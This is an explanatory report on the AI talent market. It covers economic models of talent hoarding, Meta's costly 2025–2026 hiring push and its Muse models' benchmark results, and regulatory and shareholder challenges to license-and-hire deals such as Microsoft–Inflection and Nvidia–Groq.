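If the large company buys the startup, the engineer has no other suitable employer. The company pays the owners 8, the profit they would have made by keeping her on a wage of 2, and pays her 2. She produces 12, so the company makes a profit of 2. The engineer is worse off, because without the large company she would have earned the same wage and still enjoyed her job. The move also destroys value, since her work and enjoyment at the startup were worth 13 together.

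An engineer with no attachment to the startup can also lose out. Suppose she produces 10 there but only 8 at the large company, which threatens to bid for her if the startup's owners refuse to sell. The startup would have to pay her 8 to keep her, leaving a profit of 2, so the owners will accept a price of 2. After paying them 2 and her a wage of 2, the large company makes a profit of 4, even though she produces less there than at the startup.

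In the model, owning shares protects employees only if the shares let them veto the sale. A founder with a large stake may therefore gain from a deal that harms her colleagues.

Bar-Isaac and colleagues also considered larger teams. Buying a whole startup means paying for people the buyer can't use, so hiring directly becomes more attractive when the buyer wants only a few of them. License-and-hire deals avoid this problem because the buyer takes only the staff it wants. The same economists apply their theory to these deals in *Anticompetitive Effects of Acquihires* (PYMNTS, 2025), arguing that buying out investors can be cheaper than competing for the workers.

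### How well the models fit the AI labor market

The wage model fits AI least well. It assumes that only a few employers can make full use of a specialist, and Bar-Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that other potential buyers would weaken the motive. A leading AI researcher can choose among several rich developers or raise money for a startup. The pay packages Google gave the people it hired from Windsurf seem well above the lowest wage they would have accepted.

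That doesn't quite refute the model, since the same people might have earned even more in an open auction, and less famous employees may have fewer choices. But specialists acting together can have a lot of power. Nocke, Bar-Isaac and Johnson (2025), in slides for a workshop at the UK's competition authority, cite OpenAI's staff, whose threat to move to Microsoft in 2023 helped reverse the board's firing of Sam Altman.

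Hoarding researchers is less attractive when a company has several rivals. If another developer has already caught up with the leader, the leader protects little profit by keeping a researcher from a third. Benkert and colleagues found that the motive to hoard disappears as the number of competitors grows large. The decline isn't always steady, and in one of their examples hoarding was more common with three companies than with two, because an extra competitor also raises the chance that someone else will make good use of the team. A dominant company has the strongest motive because it has the most to lose. With about five developers at the frontier, it's unclear from the theory whether hoarding pays.

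The likelihood of hoarding depends partly on the order of bidding. Benkert and colleagues think their main model suits young, little-known startups. They cite a Federal Trade Commission study of smaller acquisitions by five large technology companies in the 2010s, which found that more than half of the targets had fewer than ten employees. Character.AI, Inflection and Groq were well known and had raised large sums, so other developers could easily have bid for them. The version of the model with simultaneous offers fits those deals better, and hoarding is less likely in that version.

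New companies make it even harder to keep researchers from rivals. When a leading company pays billions to hire teams for this purpose, it encourages other researchers to form teams and investors to finance them, which raises n in the bidding example.

Researchers' preferences affect the price of hiring them. Someone who believes in her employer's mission costs more to hire away, and might refuse any offer. Bar-Isaac and colleagues mention WhatsApp's founders, who gave up hundreds of millions of dollars by leaving Facebook after disagreements over privacy. A large developer's compute often helps it recruit, because a researcher may get far more done there than at a startup. But if she would, hiring her is probably efficient. A developer that hires her only to keep her from others has little reason to give her much compute. She would soon notice, and her skills and reputation would suffer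 if she stayed.

The researcher can also quit, so the leader must keep outbidding rivals for her, and the 2 in the bidding example is a yearly cost. A patent, by contrast, can block rivals for up to twenty years. Google rehired Noam Shazeer in 2024, and he now works for OpenAI. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* argues that regulators will struggle to show harm to consumers if the people hired remain free to leave.

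### Telling hoarding from ordinary hiring

Mark Meador, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that companies may hire talent "to preempt rivals from accessing it", American Action Forum reports. The price of a hire can't show whether this was the motive, so better evidence would have to come from inside the company. Executives might say in messages that they value a hire mainly for what a rival would lose, or an expensive researcher might get hardly any compute and no important project. Another sign would be a developer making offers only after a rival had done so, then losing interest when the rival withdrew.

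Outsiders have seen little evidence that companies hire researchers to keep them from rivals, and some of what they can see points to ordinary hiring. Both Google and Nvidia had work for the people they hired. Google made Shazeer a technical leader of its Gemini models, and Nvidia put Groq's designs into a product. Either company may also have been glad to keep these people from competitors.

Layoffs offer a more indirect test. Benkert and colleagues predict that hoarding leads companies to hire more people. They also predict more layoffs when a downturn is likely to hit competitors too, because a company no longer fears that competitors will make good use of the people it lets go. They quote the technology commentator John Gruber, who blamed the industry's layoffs around 2022 mainly on large companies hiring people to keep them from competitors. But those companies had also expanded during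 the pandemic because demand was high and borrowing was cheap, and we can't separate the two causes by counting layoffs.

How long people stay also doesn't show whether a company hired them to keep them from a rival. Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite a study of technology startups in which employees who joined through an acquisition stayed for 1.75 years, compared with 3.1 years for similar people hired directly. Hoarding could explain the difference, but so could the acquired employees' preference for working at startups.

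The evidence is better for a related practice in the drug industry, where a company buys a competitor's project to shut it down. Benkert and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of pharmaceutical acquisitions were of this kind. Drug projects leave records that outsiders can follow from one owner to the next, but nobody publishes a comparable record of what AI researchers work on after a deal. Truth on the Market's *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories* rightly calls the evidence on acquihires unsettled.

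Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, which is skeptical of the hoarding theory, mentions accounts of AI scientists receiving large sums to sit out a year on garden leave before joining a rival. These reports are the most suggestive because an employer that pays for an idle year clearly gains from keeping the researcher away from rivals. But the year also gives the employer's secrets time to go out of date, which could be worth the money even if the researcher's talent were easy to replace.

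## What did the pay war that Meta began in 2025 cost, and what did it achieve?

Meta began its hiring spree because its own models had fallen behind. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception. The American Bazaar reported that Meta had also delayed a much larger model, Behemoth, over internal doubts about its performance. Meta still had no reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before it answers, while OpenAI and Google were concentrating on such models.

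Meta had also been losing experienced people. *The ‘Meta AI mafia’ brain drain continues* (Goldman, 2024) described at least three senior departures in the spring of 2024, after earlier losses to startups.

Pay was already rising before Meta acted. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Google DeepMind had offered some researchers $20 million a year. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered much more and contacted many of the candidates himself.

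### Who joined

Alexandr Wang came to Meta through the Scale AI deal in June 2025. On June 30 Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that Wang would be chief AI officer and lead a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub.

The memo named 11 other recruits: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice startup. Several of the OpenAI recruits had helped build its reasoning models, which was experience Meta lacked. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became the new organization's chief scientist in July.

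Meta soon hired Ruoming Pang, who had run the team building Apple's AI models, and Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. By October 2025 Meta had hired more than 50 researchers from competitors, according to *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs amid ongoing reorganization* (Silberling, 2025). Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, joined Meta that month.

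Meanwhile, Meta was cutting other AI staff. Wang announced about 600 job cuts on October 22, writing in a memo quoted by R&D World that with fewer people "each person will be more load-bearing". Press reports at the time said the cuts spared TBD Lab, the small group inside the organization where many of the expensive recruits worked. SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs* reported that Wang also promised in the memo to keep hiring leading researchers.

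### What Meta offered

US companies have to publish their top executives' pay but not their researchers', so the best-known pay figures come from journalists' sources or from competitors. Meta has disputed several of them.

| Offer | Reported amount | Origin of the figure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Signing bonuses of $100 million | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Meta's technology chief called this misleading; one recruit called it "fake news" |
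| OpenAI researchers | Up to $300 million over four years, with over $100 million in the first | *Wired* | Meta said the report misrepresented the packages |
| Ruoming Pang | Over $200 million over several years | Bloomberg | Not confirmed |
| Matt Deitke | About $250 million over four years, perhaps $100 million of it in the first | *The New York Times* | Not confirmed |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | *The Wall Street Journal* | Meta called the description inaccurate |

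Altman stood to gain from the $100 million story, which made Meta look desperate and his own staff look loyal. He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, but less than two weeks later Zuckerberg's memo listed seven who had. Meta, for its part, disputed the form of the payments more clearly than the size of the largest ones. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior recruits could get offers of that size and that the money came in several forms, not as a signing bonus.

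Deitke was 24 and had recently left a doctoral program to help found a startup. According to the *Times*, he turned down an offer of about $125 million from Meta, met Zuckerberg, and then received an offer twice as large.

Tulloch's figure is the least informative of the five. It is for an offer he refused in the summer of 2025, and it depended on top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. Nobody has published the terms on which he joined a few months later.

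### How a package is built

A large offer usually combines a salary, a signing bonus, shares and extra payments for meeting targets. The salary is the smallest part, often under $1 million a year. An employee who leaves early may have to repay the signing bonus.

Most of the pay is in shares that vest over several years. An employer normally sets the number of shares at the start, so the amount the employee receives depends on the share price. Meta's shares cost around $200 in March 2022 and March 2023 and about $540 in August 2026, according to Gergely's *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave*, an article in a newsletter for software engineers. An engineer who was granted $400,000 of shares at $200 each got 2,000 shares, which would be worth $1.08 million at $540.

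For the recruits of 2025, by contrast, Meta's share price fell. It was about $740 when Zuckerberg announced the new organization, and a package worth $100 million that day had lost about 27% of its value by August 2026, unless its terms protected the recruit against a fall.

Performance conditions make a headline total even less certain. A package may promise extra shares if the company's stock reaches a given price or a project succeeds, so a journalist who adds up every possible payment reports the most the person could get. Some of Meta's offers reportedly had deadlines of only a few days, which would leave the current employer little time to prepare a counteroffer.

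Tulloch's reported offer can serve as an example, with invented terms, of what someone receives who leaves after 11 months:

| Assumed terms of a $1.5 billion package over six years | Received after 11 months |
|---|---|
| All of it vests evenly, month by month | $229 million |
| Half vests evenly, and half depends on targets not yet met | $115 million |
| As above, and the shares have lost a quarter of their value | $86 million |
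| Nothing vests in the first year | $0 |

All four cases fit the same headline. A generous signing bonus or faster early vesting would raise the result, and *Wired* reported that some of Meta's offers vested many of the shares in the first year. Vested shares are taxed as ordinary pay, so a Californian at the top tax rates keeps less than half of their value.

### How rivals tried to keep their staff

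OpenAI raised pay across much of its workforce. In August 2025, according to The Verge, it gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its employees. The bonuses ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million and vested over two years. In October, OpenAI let current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. This took away one of Meta's advantages, which was that its employees can sell their shares on the stock market the day they vest. In December, OpenAI stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares to vest, which made joining less risky.

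These changes were expensive. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, based on figures the company had shown investors. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees, so the total was about $6 billion, and it went to far more people than Meta had targeted.

Google DeepMind had started earlier. Reuters reported in May 2025 that it had given AI researchers extra share grants outside the normal yearly round, and that some grants vested over three years instead of four. With faster vesting, researchers receive more each year but don't have to stay as long to collect the full grant.

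Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers one by one. He said in a July 2025 podcast interview that Anthropic assigned each employee to a level and paid everyone at that level the same. He argued that being targeted by Zuckerberg was partly luck, and that someone Meta picked shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. The policy avoided resentment among the people Meta hadn't called, and Anthropic could afford it because its shares were rising fast.

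Anthropic's success has left Amodei concerned that new recruits are coming for the money and not for the company's mission, a source told Axios for *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

### Who refused, and why

*Wired* reported in July 2025 that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines, with one offer above $1 billion, and that none had accepted. Some doubted Wang, who had built a data business but never led a research laboratory. Others didn't want to work on Meta's social media products. The people Meta approached also owned shares in Thinking Machines, which investors had just valued at $12 billion, so they could refuse Meta and still become rich.

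Sutskever rejected Meta's attempt to buy Safe Superintelligence outright, and he stayed when Gross left. Amodei, who like Altman was not a neutral source, said that many Anthropic employees had refused Meta's offers and that some wouldn't talk to Zuckerberg.

The reasons people gave for refusing match what Axios heard researchers generally want: computing power, influence over what their employer builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. But a refusal can also be part of a negotiation. Deitke accepted a second offer after rejecting the first, and Tulloch joined in the autumn after refusing in the summer.

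### What the push cost Meta

The only large cost on public record is Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale. The money bought nearly half of a working company, although that stake probably lost value when several customers reduced their business with Scale.

The total cost of the researchers' pay can only be estimated as a range. Paying 50 people an average of $10 million each over four years would cost $500 million, while paying each of them $300 million, the maximum *Wired* reported, would cost $15 billion, or $3.75 billion a year. The true figure is almost certainly far below the top of that range, and recruits who left early reduced the total by giving up unvested shares.

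Meta spent about $72 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2025. The highest estimate of the recruits' yearly pay is about 5% of that. If making the equipment 5% more productive is worth 5% of what it cost, the recruits would have justified their pay with a 5% improvement, and probably with a much smaller one. This calculation favors Meta, because much of the equipment runs its advertising and social networks, where a better training method makes little difference.

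The damage extended to staff who weren't stars. In May 2026 Meta laid off about 10% of its engineers and moved another 20–30% from infrastructure and product teams to labeling data for AI training, according to Gergely, in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*. Many of them began looking for other jobs. When senior engineers resigned, Meta, which had seldom made counteroffers, began offering them between $400,000 and more than $1 million in shares vesting over three years.

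The grants often failed to keep people. Gergely confirmed that three engineers with offers from Anthropic also had counteroffers from Meta worth over $1 million. Two left immediately, and the third accepted Meta's grant but forfeited it a month later by leaving for Anthropic. Another engineer had been ready to take a pay cut to join Google, but used Meta's grant to get a better offer from Google and left for more money. These accounts suggest that offering more money is too late once someone has decided to leave, but they come from a small group of unhappy people and don't show how many others took the grants and stayed.

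### What the Muse models achieved

Meta released no new frontier model for a year after Llama 4. Muse Spark, the first model from its new organization, came out in April 2026. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, according to *Muse Spark* (2026) by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18.

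The comparison slightly overstates Meta's progress because Llama 4 Maverick wasn't a reasoning model, so part of the gain came from adopting a method that other developers were already using. Still, Meta had hired people from OpenAI to close this gap.

Later releases came quickly. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) and, for October, from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

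| Month in 2026 | Meta's best model | Score | Highest-scoring model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because Artificial Analysis keeps revising the index. The first Muse Spark scored 52 in April but 43 on the version of the index in use by July. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added harder office tasks and gave more weight to private test questions, which developers can't train for. The September score is for a version of the model that only Meta's partners could use at the time, and the public version scored 61.

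Other rankings are broadly similar. In July Muse Spark 1.1 ranked sixth on Text Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. It was only average at agentic coding. By September Muse Spark 1.3 was scoring about the same as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on a separate coding index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

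The close second place didn't last. Muse Wonder scored 44 on the version of the index in use in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, with newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI above it. Muse Wonder is a different model from Muse Wonder Full, so Meta didn't simply drop from 56 to 44, but Muse Wonder was still a large 16 points behind the third-placed model. Meta was more competitive on price, with its small model Muse Ember the cheapest available at its level.

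### Who left

*Wired* reported in August 2025 that two researchers had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. A year later, Axios reported that several prized recruits had left Meta quickly, some for OpenAI.

Jiahui Yu, one of the seven people from OpenAI named in Zuckerberg's memo, left Meta in August 2026 after about 14 months. Tulloch followed in September after about 11 months. According to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), he had put off leaving until Meta launched its new Muse assistant and models, and his reasons for leaving were unclear.

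In late June 2026, Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a safety startup, including the Berkeley professor Dawn Song. About three months later it let the group go. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn’t work out as planned," a spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. The company blamed a clash of working styles, according to 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, and said its safety work would continue.

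The largest reported figure for researchers leaving Meta, more than 200, comes from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. That is several times the number of people Meta hired from competitors in the summer of 2025, so most of the 200 were probably other staff, and the figure is a poor guide to how many of the expensive recruits have left.

Meta has also kept hiring. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that the company hired Metz from OpenAI in August 2026. Meta was also among the companies that recruited from SpaceXAI after more than 50 researchers and engineers left, according to Wayt in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*.

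### Was it worth the money?

The best argument for the hiring push is that Meta went from the embarrassment of Llama 4 to a model within a few points of the leader in about 17 months. Meta already had plenty of money and chips when Llama 4 failed, and new staff were one of the main changes after that. They included researchers who had built reasoning models elsewhere, and the first thing they delivered was a competitive reasoning model.

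Meta also changed other things. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company began completely rebuilding its AI development in August 2025 and trained its newest models at Prometheus, a data center with about a gigawatt of power. *Muse Wonder* attributes Muse Wonder Full's better results on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger underlying models. This suggests that computing power mattered at least as much as talent, although Meta still needed people who knew how to use it. Thousands of engineers without nine-figure pay packages also contributed by labeling data, which Meta required them to do.

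Meta could apparently have caught up for less, since other developers reached similar scores without a comparable hiring spree. On the September index, the public version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 both scored 61, and GLM-5.3, from the much smaller Z.ai, scored 60. Z.ai may have saved money by learning from models that others built first, but Meta could have done the same.

Gergely makes a different criticism, that Meta treated its engineers as interchangeable and created a "mercenary" culture in which people stay only for the money. The resignations partly support this, but they followed the layoffs and forced transfers of 2026, and Meta could have hired its star researchers without doing either.

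The hires probably helped Meta catch up, at a price it could easily afford, but they haven't given it a lead. The departures are weaker evidence of failure than they look, because someone hired to fix a training process may do their most valuable work in the first year, and Meta keeps the software and trained models when they leave. Tulloch stayed until the launch. If Meta's next models fall further behind without him and Yu, it will be harder to justify having paid so much for about a year of their time.

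## Can regulators or shareholders stop license-and-hire deals?

Meta needed no permission to hire researchers from OpenAI one at a time. Governments do review mergers, and a license-and-hire deal looks more like a merger because the buyer takes most of a team and also pays the team's employer. Agencies in the United States, Britain and the European Union have looked into several of these deals since 2024 but have not blocked or reversed any so far. In October 2026, two former Groq engineers tried another route by suing the company's board.

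### What companies have to report

Two US laws matter most. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company from acquiring "any part" of another's shares or assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition or create a monopoly. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large acquisitions in advance, so that the government can act before the companies combine.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department review most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million, according to *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), an overview by the law firm Torys. That threshold took effect on February 17, 2026, and the FTC raises it each year as the economy grows. Companies normally wait 30 days after reporting a deal. The agencies can then demand documents, which usually adds months, but they do so for only about 2–3% of reported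 deals. To stop a deal, they have to persuade a court.

Nvidia agreed to pay Groq $17 billion, about 127 times the threshold. But the reporting duty covers only acquisitions of voting shares, assets, or control of a business that isn't a corporation. Companies argue that a license-and-hire deal involves none of these. They say that the buyer takes no shares, that hiring employees isn't a purchase of assets because employees aren't property, and that a non-exclusive license leaves the startup owning its technology.

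A separate rule weakens this argument. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* explains that companies may not structure a deal to escape reporting, and that if they do, the agencies can ignore its form and judge its substance. Suppose a buyer offers $2 billion for a startup, and its lawyers then replace the purchase with a $2 billion license and job offers to the same people because a review would take a year. An email giving that reason would be strong evidence of avoidance. An identical contract might be legitimate if the buyer had only ever wanted 30 engineers and permission to use their code. WilmerHale, also a law firm, advises clients to consider writing down why they didn't report a deal that would have been large enough to report if it had counted as a purchase of assets.

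Nvidia's own documents contain evidence both for and against treating its Groq deal as an acquisition. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told staff in an email that "we are not acquiring Groq as a company", according to Wccftech's *No, NVIDIA Isn’t Acquiring Groq, But Jensen Just Executed a ‘Surgical’ Masterclass*. Yet Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists $14.4 billion of goodwill from the deal, and US accounting rules let a company record goodwill only when it acquires a business. Accountants and antitrust lawyers define a business differently, so the goodwill doesn't settle whether the deal was an acquisition under antitrust law, but a government lawyer would certainly bring it up.

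The fine for failing to report a deal is small for a company as rich as Nvidia. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 a day, or about $19 million for a full year, which is roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia agreed to pay Groq. That would hardly discourage a buyer who expects to save a year by not reporting.

### Why a finished deal is hard to undo

WilmerHale points out that the agencies can also challenge deals that nobody had to report. They would still have to prove that the buyer acquired assets and that competition may suffer. Courts have read "assets" broadly. In 1960 a federal court in New York treated a license to distribute films on television as an acquisition of assets, though that license was exclusive.

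Even if the government won, a court would struggle to find a useful remedy. After an ordinary merger, it can order the buyer to sell the business it bought. Here it could cancel Nvidia's license, but it couldn't order 150 engineers back to Groq or make them forget what they had learned at Nvidia. Downing reported that Groq now plans to use Nvidia's equipment, so banning that equipment would hurt the startup too. A court might do more good by making Nvidia license the designs to competitors, or by letting the engineers keep their unvested shares if they leave.

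Delay makes such cases harder to win. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC lost in November 2025, when the judge found that Meta, which by then competed with TikTok, didn't hold a monopoly.

### Why Britain called Microsoft–Inflection a merger

The most detailed official reasoning comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). British law doesn't generally require companies to report mergers, but the CMA can investigate them on its own initiative. On July 16, 2024, it opened a formal inquiry into Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, and it cleared the deal on September 4, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024).

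Under British law, a merger happens when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise can be just part of what a business does, so Microsoft didn't have to buy Inflection itself for the law to apply.

The CMA concluded in its *Summary of phase 1 decision* that acquiring a team with relevant know-how may count as a merger even if the buyer gets nothing else. It reasoned that chatbots and foundation models, the large models that can serve many purposes, soon go out of date unless someone keeps developing them, so the development team is at the core of the business.

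Microsoft hired Inflection's team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and got a non-exclusive license to use Inflection's technology in a range of ways, according to Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring*. The CMA decided that the people, their know-how and the license together gave Microsoft Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. Its guidance already said that a transfer of employees alone could be enough, but it had never ruled on a deal like this, as the law firm Weil noted.

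*Microsoft gained 'know-how' with Inflection AI arrangement, UK regulator says* (Menon, 2024) quotes the CMA's term for what Microsoft gained, "collective know-how". The word "collective" helps distinguish this deal from ordinary hiring. Ten engineers hired from one team bring their individual skills, as ten hired from different companies would, but they also know how to work together and which experiments the team has already tried. With a license, they can also continue from the same code.

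The deal also had to pass a size test. At the time, either the target's annual UK sales had to exceed £70 million, or the two businesses together had to supply at least a quarter of some product or service in Britain. Inflection was far too small to meet the first condition, so the CMA had to rely on the second. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to examine a deal if one company has a third of a UK market and UK sales above £350 million, and the other has some connection to Britain. This makes it easier to investigate a large company's deal with a startup that sells something different.

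### Why Britain then cleared it

The CMA looked for harm to competition in foundation models and in consumer chatbots. It found plenty of competition between model developers and didn't regard Inflection's products as a significant constraint on anyone, according to *CMA clear Microsoft’s hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review* by CRA, an economics consultancy with a team on the case. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, specialized in emotional intelligence but had a small market presence. Its service for businesses was at an early stage and posed little threat to Microsoft, Sharecast's *CMA clears Microsoft acquisition of Inflection AI assets* reported.

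These reasons are based on Inflection's position in 2024. The company had raised $1.3 billion less than a year before the deal, and nobody can know whether it would have become a serious competitor. But a regulator needs evidence that a startup would have succeeded, and there was little in Pi's small following.

In Steptoe's *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA's Decision*, Scanlan, a lawyer, warned that a vast number of companies might now have to check whether their hiring counts as a merger. That seems exaggerated for ordinary recruitment, since Microsoft hired nearly the whole team and also took a license. But the CMA set no minimum share of a team that must move, so it is unclear whether a deal like Google's with Character.AI, in which about 30 of 130 people moved, would count.

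### Germany, the European Union and Canada

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, agreed in November 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, but it could not review the deal because Inflection did too little business in Germany. German law covers some purchases of companies with low sales, but only if the price is above €400 million and the target has substantial operations in the country.

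The European Commission also considered the deal a merger. Inflection's sales were below the EU's thresholds, so the Commission relied on requests from seven member states to take the case. On September 3, 2024, the day before the British clearance, the EU's highest court ruled that countries can't refer a merger they have no power to review themselves. That case concerned the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail. The seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the Inflection case about two weeks later.

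The Commission can still review small deals referred by countries that have the power to review them. Italy, for example, referred Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, which the Commission approved in December 2024. According to WilmerHale, the outgoing head of the Commission's antitrust department reportedly said in August 2025 that it was encouraging member states to refer acquihires too, and Torys described the same policy in summer 2026. The thresholds themselves haven't changed, and a deal can go unreviewed if no country with the power to review it acts. Torys thinks existing Canadian law could apply to some of these deals, though Canada's Competition Bureau hasn't addressed them specifically.

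### Investigations in the United States

The press reported in June and July 2024 that the FTC was looking into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept. Neither inquiry has led to a public case.

The FTC returned to the subject in January 2026, when its next chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it was beginning to examine whether companies should have reported some AI deals, and whether some had broken the rule against avoidance. He ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" but said guidance might come within months. WilmerHale listed other steps the FTC could take, such as changing the reporting rules or ordering companies to supply information for a broad study. Companies apparently still lacked clear rules by the summer, when Torys suggested that they consider lobbying for some. Torys also reported that Omar Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had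 called acquihires a "red flag".

Members of Congress wanted faster action. In February 2026, several senators wrote to both agencies that these transactions "function as de facto mergers". In March, three days after Nvidia announced a processor that uses Groq's technology, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) asked the company for the terms of the deal in *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to NVIDIA on Groq Deal*.

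Senator Warren's office (2026) argued that a license to Groq's designs is worth less to other chipmakers now that the people who would have improved those designs work for Nvidia. This answers the companies' main legal argument, which is that other chipmakers are still free to license the designs. The answer is persuasive because chip designs age quickly, but it would be less so if a competitor of Nvidia paid Groq a substantial sum for a license.

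The Justice Department began investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq soon after Nvidia announced it in December 2025. The inquiry became public in September 2026, when *The New York Times* reported that the department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says the department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could impose a fine, but was unlikely to try to reverse the deal. Nvidia responded that the deal promoted innovation, rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. The department has not announced a result.

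The Clayton Act covers a purchase of part of a company's assets, even without a change of control. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, expects the case to be hard to prove because antitrust law generally looks for a change of control, and a non-exclusive license doesn't transfer control. This overstates that difficulty. The government will find it harder to show that a license combined with hiring is a purchase at all, and that Nvidia chose this form to escape review.

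The government has a better case against Nvidia on harm to competition than the CMA had against Microsoft. Nvidia leads the market for AI chips, and Groq designed competing chips for running AI models.

### The lawsuit by Groq's shareholders

Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, both former Groq engineers, sued in Delaware on October 2, 2026, 권 reported. They allege that Groq's board gave the company's technology and engineers to Nvidia without a shareholder vote or a process aimed at getting the best price, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. They say ordinary shareholders lost billions of dollars and were left with shares in little more than a shell. Law360 lists Groq's directors and a former officer as defendants, and 권 also lists Nvidia.

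Delaware law requires a shareholder vote before a company sells, leases or exchanges "all or substantially all" of its assets. Judges consider how much of the company's value is leaving and whether the sale changes the nature of the business. In a well-known case from 1974, the court let a conglomerate sell its oil business without a vote because the business made up only about 26% of its assets. The figures for Groq support both sides:

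| Measure | Figure | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who joined Nvidia | About 90%, according to Axios' sources | Shareholders |
| Price Nvidia agreed to pay Groq, compared with Groq's valuation in August 2026 | $17 billion against $3.5 billion | Shareholders |
| Part of the price that Nvidia recorded as existing technology | $2.5 billion of $16.9 billion | Board |
| Shares, products and customer contracts sold | None | Board |

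The board can argue that Nvidia paid mostly for a team, and that shareholders never owned the team. Groq still owns its designs and runs its cloud service. The shareholders can reply that Nvidia paid the $17 billion to Groq, and that a company would be unlikely to receive that much for something it didn't own.

The complaint about the process is separate. Delaware judges usually don't second-guess directors who were well informed, independent and acting in good faith. They look more closely if directors had a personal interest in the deal, so what each director stood to gain will matter. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, went to Nvidia, and the shareholders object that about $3 billion of Nvidia stock went to executives and other employees. The board can answer that this stock pays people for future work at Nvidia.

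Groq says that the suit has no basis and that the deal gave investors and employees substantial value. The $17 billion price supports the claim about value, since it was about two and a half times Groq's valuation a few months earlier. Many Delaware companies also protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. The two men may also lack the right to sue. If the loss fell on Groq itself, generally only current shareholders can sue on its behalf, and Law360 calls the men former stockholders.

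The shareholders' tax complaint is that Groq would have avoided a bill of up to about $3.6 billion if Nvidia had bought its shares. The board's natural defense is that Nvidia wouldn't have waited for a merger review, so a share purchase wasn't on offer. But that defense could help the Justice Department against Nvidia, because it is very close to what the department is trying to prove. The Delaware lawsuit may also bring out emails that show why the companies chose a license.

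If the court decides that Groq needed a vote, other startups will probably hold one. That wouldn't stop many deals, because a few founders and investment funds often hold most of a startup's votes, and Delaware lets them approve a sale in writing without a meeting. Small shareholders would still be outvoted, though they might learn more about the terms. The ruling could matter more for investors' liquidation preferences, which commonly apply to a sale or an exclusive license of substantially all the company's assets. If judges treated a non-exclusive license combined with mass hiring as a sale, some investors could claim their preferences in those deals too.

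### Should governments review these deals?

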